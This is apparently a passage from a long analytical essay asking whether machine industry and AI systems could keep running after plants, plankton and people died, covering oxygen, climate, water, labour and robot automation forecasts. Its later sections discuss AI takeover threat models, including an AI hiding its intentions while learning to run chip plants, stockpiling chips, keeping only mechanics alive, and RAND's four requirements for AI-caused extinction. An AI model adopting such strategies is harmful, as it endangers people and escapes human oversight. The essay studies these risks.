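According to Duke University's *Oxygen in the atmosphere*, the air contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and photosynthesis adds about 266 billion tonnes a year. Without plants, the oxygen would last longer than the roughly 4,500 years found by dividing the first figure by the second, because decay would slow as dead matter ran out.

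The better calculation compares the oxygen in the air with the amount that all the existing dead and living matter could use up. Keeling, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of Changes in Atmospheric O2 on Human Physiology*, put the stock at 37,125 petamoles, where one petamole is 32 billion tonnes. If photosynthesis stopped and all vegetation and soil, including frozen soil, then rotted completely, the decay would use 435 petamoles:

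435 ÷ 37,125 ≈ 1.2%

Burning all the world's fossil fuels, on a high estimate of how much exists, would use another 580 petamoles, or 1.6% of the atmosphere's oxygen. More than 97% of the oxygen would remain after both losses. Oxygen pressure at sea level would fall by about 4.4 mm of mercury, from 159. That is like climbing about 230 metres, by Keeling and colleagues' conversion from pressure to altitude.

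Some published estimates of the oxygen loss are higher. *The Amazon Is Not Earth's Lungs* describes a lecture slide in which burning every living cell on Earth, except those in people, lowers oxygen from 20.9% to 20.4% of the air and raises carbon dioxide from 400 to 900 parts per million. These changes are inconsistent, because burning plant matter uses roughly one molecule of oxygen for each molecule of carbon dioxide it makes. An extra 500 parts per million of carbon dioxide is only 0.05% of the air, so oxygen should fall to about 20.85%. Even a drop to 20.4% would not stop an engine or suffocate anyone.

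Once the rotting had finished, the oxygen would go on disappearing very slowly, as erosion exposed ancient carbon in rocks to the air. Keeling and colleagues estimate that burning fossil fuels speeds up this process at least a hundredfold. Fuel burning used 917 trillion moles of oxygen in 2005, according to Scripps O2 Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so the rocks alone would use at most about 9 trillion a year:

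3.7 × 10¹⁹ moles ÷ 9 × 10¹² moles per year ≈ 4 million years

Volcanic gases and the iron and sulphur in rocks also react with oxygen, which might halve that time. It would still be millions of years, as Scientific American's *Destructive Amazon Fires Do Not Threaten Earth’s Oxygen, Expert Says* also concludes.

Many machines don't need oxygen, including solar panels, wind turbines, dams, nuclear reactors, electric motors and computers. Most of these would last longer without it, because oxygen rusts steel and feeds fires. Coal and gas power stations, diesel engines, blast furnaces and most copper smelters do need it.

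### Temperature

Decay would change the amount of carbon dioxide in the air far more than the amount of oxygen, because the air contains so little carbon dioxide, about 900 billion tonnes of carbon. *Marine ecosystem role in setting up preindustrial and future climate* (Tjiputra, Couespel and Sanders, 2025) uses a climate model with 537 billion tonnes of carbon in land plants and 2,578 billion in soil and litter. Together that is more than three times what the air holds.

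#### Carbon from dead plants and soils

Climate models warm roughly in proportion to the total carbon released. In Tjiputra and colleagues' model the ratio is 1.69 °C per thousand billion tonnes with a living ocean and 2.13 °C with a dead one. The higher ratio gives:

plants alone: 0.537 × 2.13 ≈ 1.1 °C

plants and soils: 3.115 × 2.13 ≈ 6.6 °C

This rough estimate may be too low. In the model, living land plants absorb some of the extra carbon, which dead plants couldn't do. Frozen soils may also hold more carbon than the model includes. But the simple ratio may not hold for such a large release.

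If plants died worldwide, the planet would probably warm by about an extra degree within a few decades and by several more over the following centuries. Leaves rot within a few years and tree trunks mostly within decades, or much sooner if they burn, but a lot of soil carbon stays put for centuries or millennia. *Global climate response to idealized deforestation in CMIP6 models* (Boysen, 2020) gives some support for the early part of this estimate. In simulations with nine climate models, removing forest on a very large scale made the land lose about 259 billion tonnes of carbon, with losses appearing within the first decade. That much carbon would warm the planet by about 0.46 °C.

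A more complete collapse could release the carbon more slowly. In Gilbert and Neufeld's world without microbes, dead forests could burn, but the soils would keep most of their carbon because almost nothing rots.

If ocean life died, the sea would also release carbon. Plankton take up carbon dioxide near the surface, and some of the carbon sinks into deep water when they die. Tjiputra and colleagues removed all ocean life from their model and ran it for 2,000 simulated years. The sea released roughly 730 billion tonnes of carbon, carbon dioxide in the air rose from 282 to 445 parts per million, and the surface warmed by 1.64 °C. But living land plants absorbed almost half of that carbon. In an earlier model that left out the land, carbon dioxide rose by more than 200 parts per million after 250 years, which may be closer to what would happen if life on land died too.

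If living things died out, more of the carbon from an industry that kept burning coal and gas would also stay in the air. In Tjiputra and colleagues' three scenarios, 37–65% of the carbon from fossil fuels is still in the air in 2100 with a living ocean, compared with 68–83% with a dead one. The loss of forests would raise that share further.

#### Bare ground

Removing plants also has two opposite effects on temperature. Bare soil and rock are usually paler than forest, so they reflect more sunlight, which cools the planet. But they also evaporate less water, which makes the ground hotter.

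Kleidon, Fraedrich and Heimann (2000), in *A Green Planet Versus a Desert World*, tried to find the largest effect that land plants could have on climate. They gave all ice-free land the properties of a desert in one simulation and of a dense evergreen forest in the other. Air over land averaged 9.1 °C in the desert world and 7.9 °C in the green one, and some regions were up to 8 °C hotter without plants in certain seasons. The global averages differed by only 0.3 °C, but they held sea temperatures fixed, so the simulations left out any warming or cooling of the sea in response.

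Lovelock was therefore right about his conifer, at least locally. Evaporation cools the tree, but the vapour releases that heat when it condenses higher in the air, so the planet cools less than the tree does.

But plants may also warm a planet by darkening its surface. *Impact of vegetation albedo on the habitability of Earth-like exoplanets* (2024) models imaginary planets, including a dry version of the Earth with oceans on only 30% of its surface. Dark forests make that planet up to 12 °C hotter than bare rock does, and grassland makes it about 5 °C hotter. The effect would be smaller on the real Earth, which has much less land, but on some planets it could outweigh all the other effects of plants on temperature. Boysen's results suggest that large-scale deforestation on Earth would cause warming overall, because the released carbon would warm the planet more than the brighter ground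 would cool it. The net effect of these two changes if all plants were lost is less certain than either the carbon or the rainfall results.

#### The slow removal of carbon dioxide

The cooling that Lovelock cared about most works over far longer periods. Rain absorbs carbon dioxide and becomes slightly acidic, the acid dissolves rock, and rivers carry the products to the sea, where shell-building organisms turn them into limestone. In simplified form:

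CaSiO₃ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + SiO₂

Roots and soil microbes speed up this reaction by breaking rock apart and adding acids. The reaction also happens without life, and faster in a warm, wet climate, so it would partly make up for the loss of plants.

Over the past 420 million years, the Sun's brightening has added about 9 watts of heating per square metre, while falling carbon dioxide has removed about 10, according to *Atmospheric carbon dioxide concentration as fuel gauge*. Life did not cause all of that cooling, since some of the carbon would have gone into rock without it. Even if life had caused all of it, the solar heating it offset grew by only about 0.02 watts per square metre every million years. Doubling carbon dioxide adds nearly 4 watts per square metre, as much as the brightening Sun adds in some 180 million years.

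The death of living things wouldn't undo the past cooling either, because most of the carbon that once warmed the planet would stay in limestone, shale and coal. Like the oxygen in the air, a cool climate is partly a stock built up over time. Volcanoes would slowly warm the planet again, since they release roughly 100 million tonnes of carbon a year. If weathering stopped completely, they would need about 9,000 years to release as much carbon as the air now holds, and the sea would absorb a large share of it.

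Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that the Sun would become too hot for life in several hundred million years, while Discover's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future* puts the date at about a billion years away. He worried that the planet might overheat sooner. According to Springer Nature Communities' *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene*, he wrote that it is "old and frail" and that an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could push it past 47 °C, after which the heating would become irreversible. The Earth's average temperature today is about 15 °C, and even 6.6 °C of warming from dead plants and soils would leave it far below that threshold.

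Well before then, warming of several degrees would make some sites unusable and cooling more expensive. *Which causes of ecological collapse would also damage industry* covers the temperatures that hardware and people can withstand.

Machines could also replace the cooling that life provides, as Lovelock said. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, and offsetting the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide would mean reflecting roughly another 1.5% of that. Fine particles high in the air would do this more cheaply than mirrors, but someone would have to keep replacing them. Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry's *No Undo for Climate Change* explains that the water cycle responds differently to sunlight and to greenhouse warming, so reflecting sunlight can't restore both the old temperature and the old rainfall. This would matter more for farming than for factories.

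### Rain, rivers and silt

Plants return much of the rain that falls on land to the air, and some of it falls again further inland. Kleidon and colleagues' two worlds show how large the effect could be. The figures are in thousands of cubic kilometres a year:

| | Desert world | Green planet |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and snow on land | 71 | 137 |
| Evaporation from land, including through leaves | 31 | 108 |
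| River runoff | 37 | 28 |

The desert world gets about half as much rain on land as the green world but has about a third more water in its rivers. Plants in the green world bring more rain, then evaporate most of it. Evaporation from the sea supplies new water to the land in both worlds, and is slightly higher in the desert world.

The river result is partly due to the experiment's design. In the green world, water could not drain out of the soil, and it could run off the surface only when the soil was full. The real Earth is also between the two worlds, so losing today's plants would have smaller effects than the table suggests. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the world's rivers would dry up without forests.

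The distribution of rainfall would change more than the total. Large parts of Africa, South Asia and Australia had a forest climate in the green world and an arid one in the desert world. South America and the regions outside the tropics had broadly the same type of climate in both. The result is surprising for the Amazon, because many scientists expect it to dry out if it loses enough trees. The model is also more than 25 years old.

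#### Dams

Hydropower supplies about a seventh of the world's electricity. Extra runoff from a dead landscape would help only if the water reached dams at a usable rate. Kleidon and colleagues gave their desert world only 10 cm of soil, which would hold very little rain, so rivers would flood after storms and shrink soon afterwards. A large reservoir could store some of the floodwater, but a small one would have to let it pass.

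Silt is a more serious problem. Reservoirs around the world already lose roughly 0.5 to 1 per cent of their capacity to it each year, and roots hold much of the remaining soil on the hillsides. If erosion above a dam became ten times faster, a reservoir that would have taken 150 years to fill with silt might fill in 15.

Something like this has happened on China's Yellow River, which drains a region of loose, easily eroded soil. The Sanmenxia dam began holding back water in 1960, and within about four years silt had filled roughly 40% of its storage. Engineers cut new outlets low in the dam to flush the silt through. The dam still works, but with less than half its originally planned generating capacity. Operators elsewhere could do the same, and an industry could replace the lost power with solar panels or reactors. Operators would have to start quickly in steep river basins, where the roots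 of dead trees lose their grip on the soil within several years.

#### Cooling and process water

Most coal, gas and nuclear power stations need water for cooling. *Jellyfish-hit French nuclear plant shuts down three reactors* (Crellin, 2026) reports that one reactor in northern France was offline for most of the summer of 2026 because its river was too low. Industrial Info Resources' *Jellyfish, Heat and Drought Sting European Power Generation* describes low rivers limiting nuclear and hydropower output in several parts of Europe. This happened while the continent's forests were still standing, so the plants already had little spare water.

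Power stations can operate without river water for cooling. Many use seawater, and others blow air over the pipes, which costs more and lowers their output by a few per cent. The Palo Verde nuclear plant, in the Arizona desert, uses treated sewage from the Phoenix area, so its water supply would shrink if starvation reduced the area's population.

Desalination could supply factories and mines that do need fresh water. Industry, including power stations, takes roughly 700 cubic kilometres of it a year. At 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, desalinating all of that would use:

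700 billion m³ × 3.5 kWh ≈ 2,450 terawatt-hours

This is about 8% of the electricity the world generates. Existing desalination plants could supply only about a twentieth of the water. But power stations use a large share of that water for cooling, and those near a coast could use untreated seawater, so the need for desalinated water would be much smaller. Sites far inland would have to pay for pumping, as the Escondida mine does, or move.

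Industry would therefore need some years of warning to cope with the loss of plants' effects on water. The loss would hardly affect a coastal factory that desalinates its own water, but a region that got most of its power from dams below steep hills could be in trouble after a few wet seasons.

### What industry would gain from a dead biosphere

Living things can also disrupt machines. The Gravelines nuclear power plant in northern France takes its cooling water from a canal connected to the North Sea. In August 2025, jellyfish clogged its filters and shut down the four reactors that were running. The other two were closed for maintenance. EDF, the operator, installed cameras at the intakes and arranged for fishing boats to catch jellyfish before they reached the plant, according to Crellin. When another swarm came a year later, three reactors shut down and a fourth went to half power. This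 cut well over half of the plant's 5.4 gigawatts, according to Farhat (2026) in *Jellyfish swarms knock out 3.2 gigawatts of French nuclear power*.

Crellin notes that scientists expect jellyfish swarms to become more common because of warming, invasive species, overfishing and the loss of predators. A partial collapse of marine life could therefore harm industry in ways that a total collapse wouldn't, since a damaged sea might have more jellyfish and a dead sea would have none.

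Ships would also benefit from a lifeless sea. Slime, weed and barnacles grow on their hulls (*biofouling*) and slow them down. A preliminary study released through the International Maritime Organization in 2021 estimated that half a millimetre of slime covering half of a hull can raise a ship's greenhouse gas emissions, and so roughly its fuel use, by 25–30%. Owners now pay for toxic paints and regular cleaning to prevent this. Operators of desalination plants also spend money on biofouling, because microbes form films on the membranes. A long algal bloom in the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman in 2008 and 2009 forced several plants to close, some for weeks.

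Microbes also damage metal and concrete. Some bacteria that live without oxygen turn sulphate into hydrogen sulphide, which attacks steel pipelines and tanks, and others make sulphuric acid that eats away at concrete sewers. A commonly repeated estimate is that microbes cause about a fifth of all corrosion, but it is based on limited measurements. Salt, water and oxygen would still rust steel without microbes.

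Without plant life, utilities would no longer have to keep trees away from power lines. The blackout of August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, developed after three high-voltage lines in Ohio touched trees that the utility had let grow too tall. Wildfires would eventually stop too.

Many of these gains would arrive late. For years after a collapse, dead forests could easily catch fire, and falling trunks would bring down power lines as growing branches do now. Floods would wash dead wood into dams and water intakes. Rotting plankton and fish could use up the oxygen in coastal water. Bacteria there would then make more hydrogen sulphide until they ran out of food.

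Bare land would also produce more dust. Dust can cut the output of solar panels by several per cent within weeks in a dry, dusty place, and operators of desert solar farms already use robots to brush the panels. Chip factories would have to change their filters more often, and engines and bearings in mines and factories would wear faster. Blowing soil can cover roads and railways, as it did on the American plains in the 1930s.

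Solar farms would gain some sunlight in a desert world, because it would be less cloudy. In Kleidon and colleagues' simulations, clouds covered 50.5% of the sky over land in the desert world and 58.4% in the green one. Based on how much sunlight each surface absorbed and reflected, very roughly a sixth more reached the ground in the desert world. The model did not include the extra dust, so the true gain would be smaller and might disappear in the dustiest places.

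The gains from a dead biosphere seem to be savings on paint, cleaning and tree-cutting. These savings are real, but they would not be a good reason to kill off the biosphere. In a region that depends on dams, the harm from erosion could outweigh all of them combined.

### A decade, a century or a million years

A lost process *binds* industry when it forces factories, mines or power stations to close or change what they do. The table gives a rough judgement of when each loss would start to bind if nearly all plants and plankton died at once.

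| What industry would lose | When the loss would bind | What industry could do |
|---|---|---|
| Roots that hold soil above dams and water intakes | Within a decade in steep river basins | Flush out silt, build other power sources |
| Plant cover that keeps dust down | Within a decade near dry, bare land | Clean panels, change filters |
| Rain that plants recycle inland | Within a decade in parts of Africa, South Asia and Australia | Desalinate seawater, cool with air, move |
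| Carbon stored in plants and soils | About a century: roughly 1 °C within decades, several degrees later | Reflect sunlight, add cooling equipment |
| Carbon that plankton carry into the deep sea | Centuries | The same |
| Weathering of rock, which plants speed up | Many thousands of years or more | Reflect sunlight, capture carbon dioxide |
| New oxygen from photosynthesis | Millions of years | Stop burning fuel |

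Premise 4 is fairly safe for the first decade if industry has enough power stations away from vulnerable rivers. It is less certain after a century. Several degrees of warming would probably not stop machine industry, but industry would have to put more resources into cooling and flood defences while also trying to replace its rubber and transformer paper. If robots and engineers were also scarce, an ordinary flood could do lasting damage.

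Lovelock's argument works best for machines that plan very far ahead. Plants and plankton have removed carbon dioxide for hundreds of millions of years without any maintenance, whereas mirrors and particles would need replacing for as long as anyone relied on them. Rival AI systems competing for next year's electricity would have little reason to preserve living systems. Machines that expected to run for a million years might reasonably keep some forests and seas alive, but they could do that without keeping people alive.

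## Human labour, the living input industry needs most

Norilsk's smelters can run without the forest around them, but they still need food brought in for the people who run them. Roughly 800 million people worldwide work in mining, manufacturing, construction and utilities. Premise 5 is that robots can do the part of this work that machine industry needs. Until they can, anything that starves people also threatens the machines, however little the machines directly need from living things.

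### From the mine to the data centre

The supply chain for the computers that run AI systems is probably the hardest part of machine industry to keep going. Globaia's *AI Backbone* (2026) maps that chain from mines for quartz, gallium and rare earths through refineries, wafer makers and chip plants to data centres. The map has 109 stages with 213 dependencies between them. At 32 stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

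Mining employed about 21 million people in 2019, according to the International Labour Organization. At an open-pit mine, workers drill holes, fill them with explosives, haul away the broken rock and repair the crushers. Refining happens in fewer places than mining. According to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), China controls 80–90% of the world's refining of silicon, gallium and rare earths.

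The American power industry alone employs about two million people, according to Whiteman (2020). A nuclear power station in the United States typically employs 500 to 800 people, and a gas-fired station often employs fewer than 50. Others work in control rooms, where they watch the load on the network and send out field crews when something breaks (*Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid*, 2020).

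TSMC has more than 80,000 employees. Its most advanced plants also rely on ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the finest circuits. ASML employs over 40,000 people, thousands of whom install and repair those machines at customers' plants. A large data centre, by contrast, may have only 100 or 200 permanent staff, who replace failed parts and look after the cooling. It looks almost automatic because nearly all the people it needs work elsewhere.

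### What would stop first

If all these people vanished at once, electricity would probably fail first. *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, a power engineer's answer, written as Una, to a newspaper column reader's question, gives estimates for North American power stations in the early 2000s. A coal station keeps 8 to 24 hours of coal in the bunkers that feed its burners, and bulldozer drivers have to keep refilling them. Its operators also have to deal with a critical alarm every one to three hours.

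| Power station | If everyone vanished | If some staff stayed and planned ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Many shut down within 12–18 hours | About 45–60 days' coal, or six months or more at reduced output |
| Gas | About 1–3 days, until pipeline pressure falls | Uncertain, since wells and pipelines need crews and most stations store little gas |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A year or more, until refuelling |
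| Hydroelectric | Days to weeks | Until an essential part fails |

The grid would fail before many of its power stations, because supply has to match demand from second to second. Una expected most of the United States and Canada to be dark within 24 hours. National Geographic expects fossil-fuel stations to shut down within a day. In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power stations went offline within a few hours, even with operators trying to prevent it.

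The estimates are old, from a time when coal supplied about half of American electricity. It now supplies less than a fifth. Solar and wind farms need no fuel, but most of them disconnect automatically when the grid fails. Those with batteries and suitable electronics can run small networks of their own, so more local networks would survive today than in 2003, though a national grid probably would not.

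Data centres would last slightly longer than the grid, because their generators often have enough fuel for more than 24 to 48 hours (Practical Engineering, 2022). Chip plants are more fragile. A half-hour power cut at a Samsung memory-chip plant in 2018 reportedly ruined tens of thousands of wafers, even though engineers were there to restart the machines.

Industry can stop after losing only some of its workers. *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic* (2015) cites estimates that an oil refinery would have to shut down if it lost 30% of its staff, and that about 90% of a water treatment plant's staff are critical to running it. A famine could therefore close refineries while most of their workers were still alive, if enough of them left to look for food.

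### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a milestone close to premise 5. She calls an AI population *self-sufficient* if the systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Premise 5 is slightly weaker, since an industry that maintained itself without growing would satisfy it.

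The definition covers what AI systems have been set up to do as well as what they can do. A system might be able to run a power station, but if people were still running all the power stations when they died, it might not be able to build and place the robots it needed in time. Cotra thinks the gap between being able to do the work and being set up to do it would be short, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own work once they could.

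In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides automation into three stages. *Adequacy* is the point at which machines can produce something in a sector, however little, without any people. At *parity*, removing the AI systems would slow the sector down more than removing the people. At *supremacy*, removing the people would increase output. She says no major sector has reached even adequacy, so removing every worker would still reduce output to zero.

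Premise 5 requires more than adequacy. A robotic chip plant that made only a few chips would count as adequate, but the industry would still shrink if its old chips failed faster than the plant replaced them.

#### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee tried to find out why their forecasts differ so much.

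They disagree first about robots' bodies. Lee thinks today's humanoids have poor hands compared with people, whose fingers are full of touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it. Cotra suspects the bodies are closer to good enough and the main thing missing is the intelligence to control them. Binder (2026) supports her view in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, noting that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so fairly crude hardware can do skilled work if something skilled controls it.

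Lee also complains about repair, which that example doesn't address. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor is no use to most employers. Lee had seen small delivery robots working well on a university campus six years earlier and expected them to be everywhere soon. They still aren't, and he suspects that maintenance costs are part of the reason.

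Lee also expects companies to stop short of full automation because it rarely pays. A simple robot bolted to the floor can do 99% of a job, and it is cheaper to hire a person to bring it the parts than to build a robot that can walk. People would then remain essential at thousands of scattered sites, such as a mine in Chile that industry needs, where someone would have to be present to do the last 1%.

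Binder treats the same leftover work as a minor problem. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. Both views can be right, because Binder asks how fast an economy with people in it could grow. But if the people die, an industry that needs them for 5% of its tasks is in nearly as much trouble as one that needs them for everything.

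Another disagreement is about *tacit knowledge*, the skills workers have that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on these tasks because chips are so profitable, and expects future systems to be good at working out the rest by trial and error. Her argument from profit applies better to chip plants than to, for example, makers of transformer paper, who have much less money to spend on automation. For such trades she relies on general-purpose robots that can learn almost any job.

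Cotra also takes seriously the possibility that very intelligent systems could skip most of this by directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Such machines might need very different inputs from today's industry, in which case premise 3 would need a new list of materials.

#### What would change their minds

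Cotra would move her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, or if machines did not take over more of the work in chip and power production. She would like to see graphs of how good robot hands are and how many humanoids factories make. Lee would move his forecast earlier if humanoids quickly became numerous, cheap and easy to repair, even with bad hands, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. A boom in specialised robots would not impress him much, because it would suggest to him that people were keeping the last 1%.

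Cotra and Lee agree on more than their dates suggest. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee doesn't object. Both expect an intermediate stage in which AI systems do the thinking and direct people through cameras and earpieces. Lee expects this stage at least a decade before robots could replace those people, but thinks it would still require tens of millions of them. Cotra can imagine it requiring only thousands.

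### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that if an AI killed everyone on Earth today, it would probably stop running too. The grid would fail, and the processors in data centres last only about five to seven years. Making new ones takes engineers whose knowledge is local and hard to copy.

The essay answers four objections:

- The AI could work out how to do everything itself. Perhaps, but until it had tried, it would be betting its future on untested skills.
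- It could test the skills first. People would find it much easier to notice an AI running its own chip plant than to detect that it was hiding its intentions.
- It could enslave or persuade the specialists. It would need all the relevant ones, and they live in many countries.
- It might not care about surviving. Then it probably has no long-term goals, which also weakens the usual argument for why it would want to kill people.

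The second answer has become weaker. Companies are openly paying to automate mines, power stations and chip plants, so an AI system could practise most of these skills as part of its ordinary work. A reader commenting on the essay also complained that it never looks at the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial solutions, such as stockpiling chips or killing most people but keeping the mechanics.

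The argument also assumes that something weighs the consequences of an ecological collapse and decides whether to cause it. A collapse might happen without any such decision, as a side effect of a conflict between AI systems. Each system could have good reason to keep its human workers alive and still contribute to a famine that killed them.

#### Four requirements from RAND

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, studied how AI might cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or a deliberate release of very powerful greenhouse gases. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the work, lists four things the AI would need: the goal of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep going without people.

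The last requirement follows from how hard it is to kill everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, so the AI would have to keep hunting survivors after society had collapsed. By then, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to the RAND report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

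The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control would have no need to hurry, because it could make people work for it for as long as it needed them. Cotra also thinks AI systems could take over while they still depended on human labour. If so, premise 5 bears on when such a system could do without people, but not on when it could gain control. People could therefore be in danger even if the premise stays false for decades.

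#### What a machine eats for breakfast

Blair Fix, author of the blog Economics from the Top Down, made a more sweeping argument in 2023. He distinguishes intelligence from *competence*, by which he means the ability to survive and reproduce. Bacteria are competent without understanding anything, because evolution has tested their methods over billions of years. A machine has a brittle "metabolism" that people designed and have to maintain. Fix asks where the robots with self-repairing circuits are, and concludes that AI poses zero existential risk unless it has a body that can sustain and copy itself.

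Fix is right that surviving takes many skills that nobody notices, which is much the same as Lee's point about tacit knowledge. But he is wrong to make robustness depend on robots that heal. An industry would be self-sufficient if its robots could repair one another with parts that other robots had made. Living cells arose without a designer, so the time evolution took is a poor guide to how long engineers would need. In 2023 Fix gave driving as an example of an everyday skill that machines struggle with, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities.

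He also guesses that ChatGPT would keep running for a few seconds at most if people stopped making repairs and cut the power. Backup generators would extend that to only a day or two.

### How much industry runs without people now

Driverless trucks have hauled ore at Rio Tinto's iron mines in Western Australia since 2008. The company reported that in 2017 each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more than a truck with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less. Staff still supervise the trucks from Perth, about 1,500 km away, and mechanics still change the tyres.

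FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, has a factory where robots build other robots, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. People still deliver the parts and repair the line. Many hydroelectric stations have no permanent staff on site, but travelling crews maintain them.

Microsoft ran one of the best tests of an unattended data centre. In 2018 it sank a sealed container with 855 servers off Scotland's Orkney Islands and left it there for two years. Six failed, compared with eight of 135 in a similar group on land. The dry nitrogen in the container and having no people around to bump the equipment may both have helped. The electricity came through a cable from the shore, where people kept the grid running.

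In chip plants, vehicles on overhead rails already carry wafers between machines, but maintenance is harder to automate. In 2024 Lam Research, which makes chip-making equipment, introduced a robot arm called Dextro that cleans chambers, replaces worn parts and tightens bolts more accurately than people do. A technician still has to move it around the plant and operate it.

Humanoid robots would be the most direct replacement for people, but they have done little real work so far. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that factories made about 16,000 of them in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. In one of the longer industrial trials, humanoids from the American company Figure loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant over about 11 months. They ran for around 1,250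 hours in total, less than one person's working year, and their forearms failed more often than any other part.

None of these sites is a supply chain. Each one ran unattended because people elsewhere supplied its power, parts and repairs, as they do for space probes that work for years alone. The difference matters more as the chain gets longer. As an invented example, suppose each of Globaia's 109 stages independently had a 99% chance of being able to run without people. The chance that all of them could is:

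0.99¹⁰⁹ ≈ 33%

A chain can sometimes bypass a failed stage, which would raise the figure. But 99% is far higher than mining or chip making has yet achieved.

### Hunger, wear and the growth of a robot workforce

Whether industry outlives its workers depends on how quickly they die, how quickly the equipment wears out, and how quickly robots can take over.

#### How quickly workers would go

A fast-spreading disease or poison could kill nearly everyone within weeks. Hunger would kill more slowly and selectively, because even if photosynthesis stopped, the world would still have at least seven months' food, spread very unevenly.

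Whoever controlled the food could choose which workers to keep. Suppose industry needed 50 million people, and that they had another 100 million family members. The grain in store just before a harvest would last them:

(900 billion kg × 3,400 kcal) ÷ (150 million people × 2,100 kcal per day) ≈ 9,700 days, or about 26 years

Factories that make food could extend this. In theory, then, a collapse that starved most of humanity wouldn't necessarily remove the workforce. In practice, the grain and the workers are scattered across many countries, grain spoils in poor stores, and starving people would fight for it. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) proposes safe housing for vital workers at their workplaces during a pandemic. This would be much harder in a famine, because a power station, for example, would also have to guard its food against hungry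 people nearby.

#### How long the equipment would last

After the power supply, processors are probably the most urgent problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 of them for 54 days, it recorded 148 faults in the processors and 72 in their memory. As a yearly rate, this is:

(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9%

If every fault were permanent, half the processors would have failed after about seven years, close to AI Impacts' figure. Many of the faults probably weren't permanent. Ordinary servers that Microsoft ran under the sea failed at a rate of less than half a per cent a year, so processors that ran cooler and less intensively might also last much longer. An AI system could switch off most of its chips and keep them as spares, which might keep it running for decades longer. It would then have much less computing power for learning to do the jobs of the people it had lost.

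#### How long a robotic core would take to grow

Binder uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. If robots did all the work and the economy reinvested its whole output in more machines, production would double about once a year, or every 20 months if only half were reinvested.

Suppose again that industry needs 50 million people working 40 hours a week, and that a robot as capable as a person can work 150 hours a week. Then:

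(50 million × 40) ÷ 150 ≈ 13 million robots

A core of 100,000 robots that doubled every year would take about seven years to reach that number, and a core of one million would take less than four. A smaller AI population would need fewer robots, but not proportionally fewer, because a single lithography machine needs nearly as many kinds of supplier as fifty do.

The yearly doubling also applies only to an economy that can already make everything it needs. A core that could build robot arms but not the chips inside them could grow only until its chips ran out. Tables of purchases do not show this problem. Binder notes that mining is only about 1% of output, so even much higher mining costs would hardly slow growth. This inference is reasonable if costs rise, but it fails if an ore becomes completely unavailable.

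Building the first few million robots with today's factories as the starting point would take most of a decade or a very large effort. Denain and Rivière think that if demand for capable robots suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. The tightest limit at first is the supply of *reducers*, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. Factories make about 3 million reducers of one type a year and each humanoid uses six of them, so current supply allows at most 500,000 humanoids a year. At 3 million humanoids a year, building 13 million would take more than four years.

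People do most of the work in that scenario. Building factories that can make 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 people. Binder expects robots to take over more of this labour as their numbers grow, but even he thinks total economic output would take several years to double from today's level, and electricity generation about four years.

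### Collapse before, during and after self-sufficiency

#### Before

If everyone died next year, most electricity supplies would fail within about a day and the data centres within two or three. A few isolated solar or hydroelectric sites might power some computers for longer, but there would be no workforce of capable robots to repair them. Premise 5 would be false, and so the asymmetry claim would be false too.

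A slower famine would probably leave a smaller industry running, because governments or companies would feed the workers who kept it running. Several million people would survive alongside the machines, so although the outcome would be terrible, machines would not have outlasted humanity.

#### During

If robots did 95% of the work, the order in which companies had automated jobs could matter more than the percentage. Suppose everyone died when robots could run the power stations but not the chip plants. AI systems would have several years to learn chip making before their processors wore out. If robots could run the chip plants but not the grid, AI systems would have about a day to learn to run it.

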